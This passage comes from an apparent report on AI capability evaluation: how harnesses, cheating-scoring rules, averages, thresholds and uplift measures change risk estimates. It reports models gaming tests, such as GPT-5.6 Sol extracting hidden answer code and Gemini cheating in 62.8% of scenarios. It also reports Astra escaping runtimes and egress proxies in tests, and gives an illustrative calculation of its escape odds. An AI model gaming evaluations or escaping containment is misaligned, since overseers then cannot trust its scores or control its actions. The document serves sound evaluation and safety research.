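A capable system may also improve its own harness. In another experiment, Astra could write and run code, and it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Evaluators who want to know what a system could achieve by itself therefore have to consider the software it could write.

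The consulting firm Booz Allen found a similar effect in cyber attacks. It gave 18 models a computer but no supporting software and scored how far each got in breaking into a defended network. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when it had an attack harness. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells a product for stopping such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the ARC-AGI-3 results support its point about harnesses.

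### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
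| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on three. Its score is 50% (5/10) if cheating counts as failure, 71% (5/7) if the tester excludes the attempts with cheating, and 80% (8/10) if cheating counts as success. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is 30 percentage points, which equals the share of attempts in which the model cheated.

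The gap in METR's results is much larger because a time horizon depends heavily on the few longest tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

Whether a score counts cheating as failure or success can also change how models compare. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On those tasks, the choice could change Astra's score by at most 0.8 percentage points, but Gemini's by up to 62.8.

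No single rule for scoring cheating suits every purpose. Counting it as failure makes sense when assessing whether a model can do honest software work, although a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. For takeover risk, the ability to get around rules is itself relevant, since a system attempting a takeover wouldn't be disqualified for cheating. But finding an answer key doesn't show that a model could complete a project that takes 270 hours. Evaluators should therefore publish the results under each rule, along with the cheating rate.

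METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post under their agreement, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI's cyber benchmarks also differ in how they score shortcuts. In one, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but got credit for exploiting a different one from memory. In another, a success counts only if the model used the intended flaw. The stricter rule is better for measuring skill at the assigned task, but the looser one is closer to a real attack, which can use any flaw that works.

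### Peaks, the capability floor and how they connect

An average can hide both a dangerous capability and a limiting weakness. On Irregular's shorter cyber exercises, Astra's success rates were 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, 100% at simulated network attacks and 52% at evading detection, for an average of 84%. That average understates the danger of a quick attack that doesn't need to stay hidden and overstates Astra's chances in a long secret operation.

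Evaluators also need to know how the abilities connect. In another OpenAI test, Astra broke through four of five runtimes (software that runs other programs) and one of three egress proxies, which control what a computer can send out. Suppose these shares were independent probabilities of success against a new target. If an escape required breaking through one of each, Astra would succeed

4/5 × 1/3 = 27%

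of the time. If either were enough, it would succeed

1 − (1/5 × 2/3) = 87%

of the time. The same two scores are fairly reassuring in one system and alarming in another. With so few targets, the percentages are only illustrative, but neither the average nor an index of unevenness such as J could distinguish the two cases.

### Thresholds and distance to harm

Developers' safety frameworks use thresholds to turn test results into decisions. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and it then needs stronger safeguards. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient result.

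Thresholds are difficult to use because they require a yes-or-no answer from uncertain evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, explains that clear cyber thresholds are hard to set because new flaws keep appearing as old ones disappear. The same skill also helps both attackers and defenders.

Anthropic faces this problem with AI research, where it considers, among other things, whether AI has doubled the pace of its development. Zvi reports that METR estimated that a different internal model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5.2, produced a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company, and potentially up to 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. He accepts its decision on biology, but asks what score would have been high enough to change it.

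In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm. Musheno compares the harm to a gate, and the actor's money, skills, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add missing rungs, but how much this matters depends on which ones the actor already has.

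An assessment of this kind would specify the harm, the actor and the bottleneck that the model eases. It would then measure how the model changes speed, scale, reliability, secrecy and the expertise required, note which human and physical obstacles remain, and consider whether the model also helps defenders.

One of Musheno's examples comes from biology. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed the work.

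On this approach, better multiplication would add almost nothing, because nearly every actor already has a calculator. The actor can also be the AI system itself, which might have plenty of technical skill but no laboratory or staff. But the approach has no common unit of distance, and testing each kind of actor with and without a model would take a lot of work. Companies would still need a threshold for acting, but they could base it on how much the model changes what an actor can do.

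Risks also vary between tasks that AI does about equally well. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six models give each of 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations two ratings from 0 to 5, one for the time or money an expert could save by working with AI and one for the added risk.

The average savings ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations, while the risks ranged from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had almost the same savings, at 3.71 and 3.74, but their risks were 3.58 and 2.69.

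Chawla and colleagues argue that better models may reduce the risks from mistakes while the risks from attackers persist or grow. If so, risk could remain uneven even if capabilities became more even. The ratings are mostly the opinions of language models, though six human experts checked some of them. The ratings cover harm in ordinary work, not takeover.

### Why ordinary settings matter too

Testing a model at its strongest can overstate the risk from ordinary use. Few people will give a model 64 subagents and more than a day to attack a browser, and most users face safeguards that testers may switch off. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its normal safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a version for authorised security work, it completed 92%. The lower figure is a better guide to what someone could do with an ordinary account, and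 the higher one to what they could do with trusted access.

Testing only the strongest configuration can understate the risk of accidents. According to All Things How, Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning mode is off by default for developers who build the model into their own software. If a hospital calculated doses with software that kept this default, its patients would be exposed to the mistakes the model makes with reasoning off, no matter how well the model scored at maximum effort.
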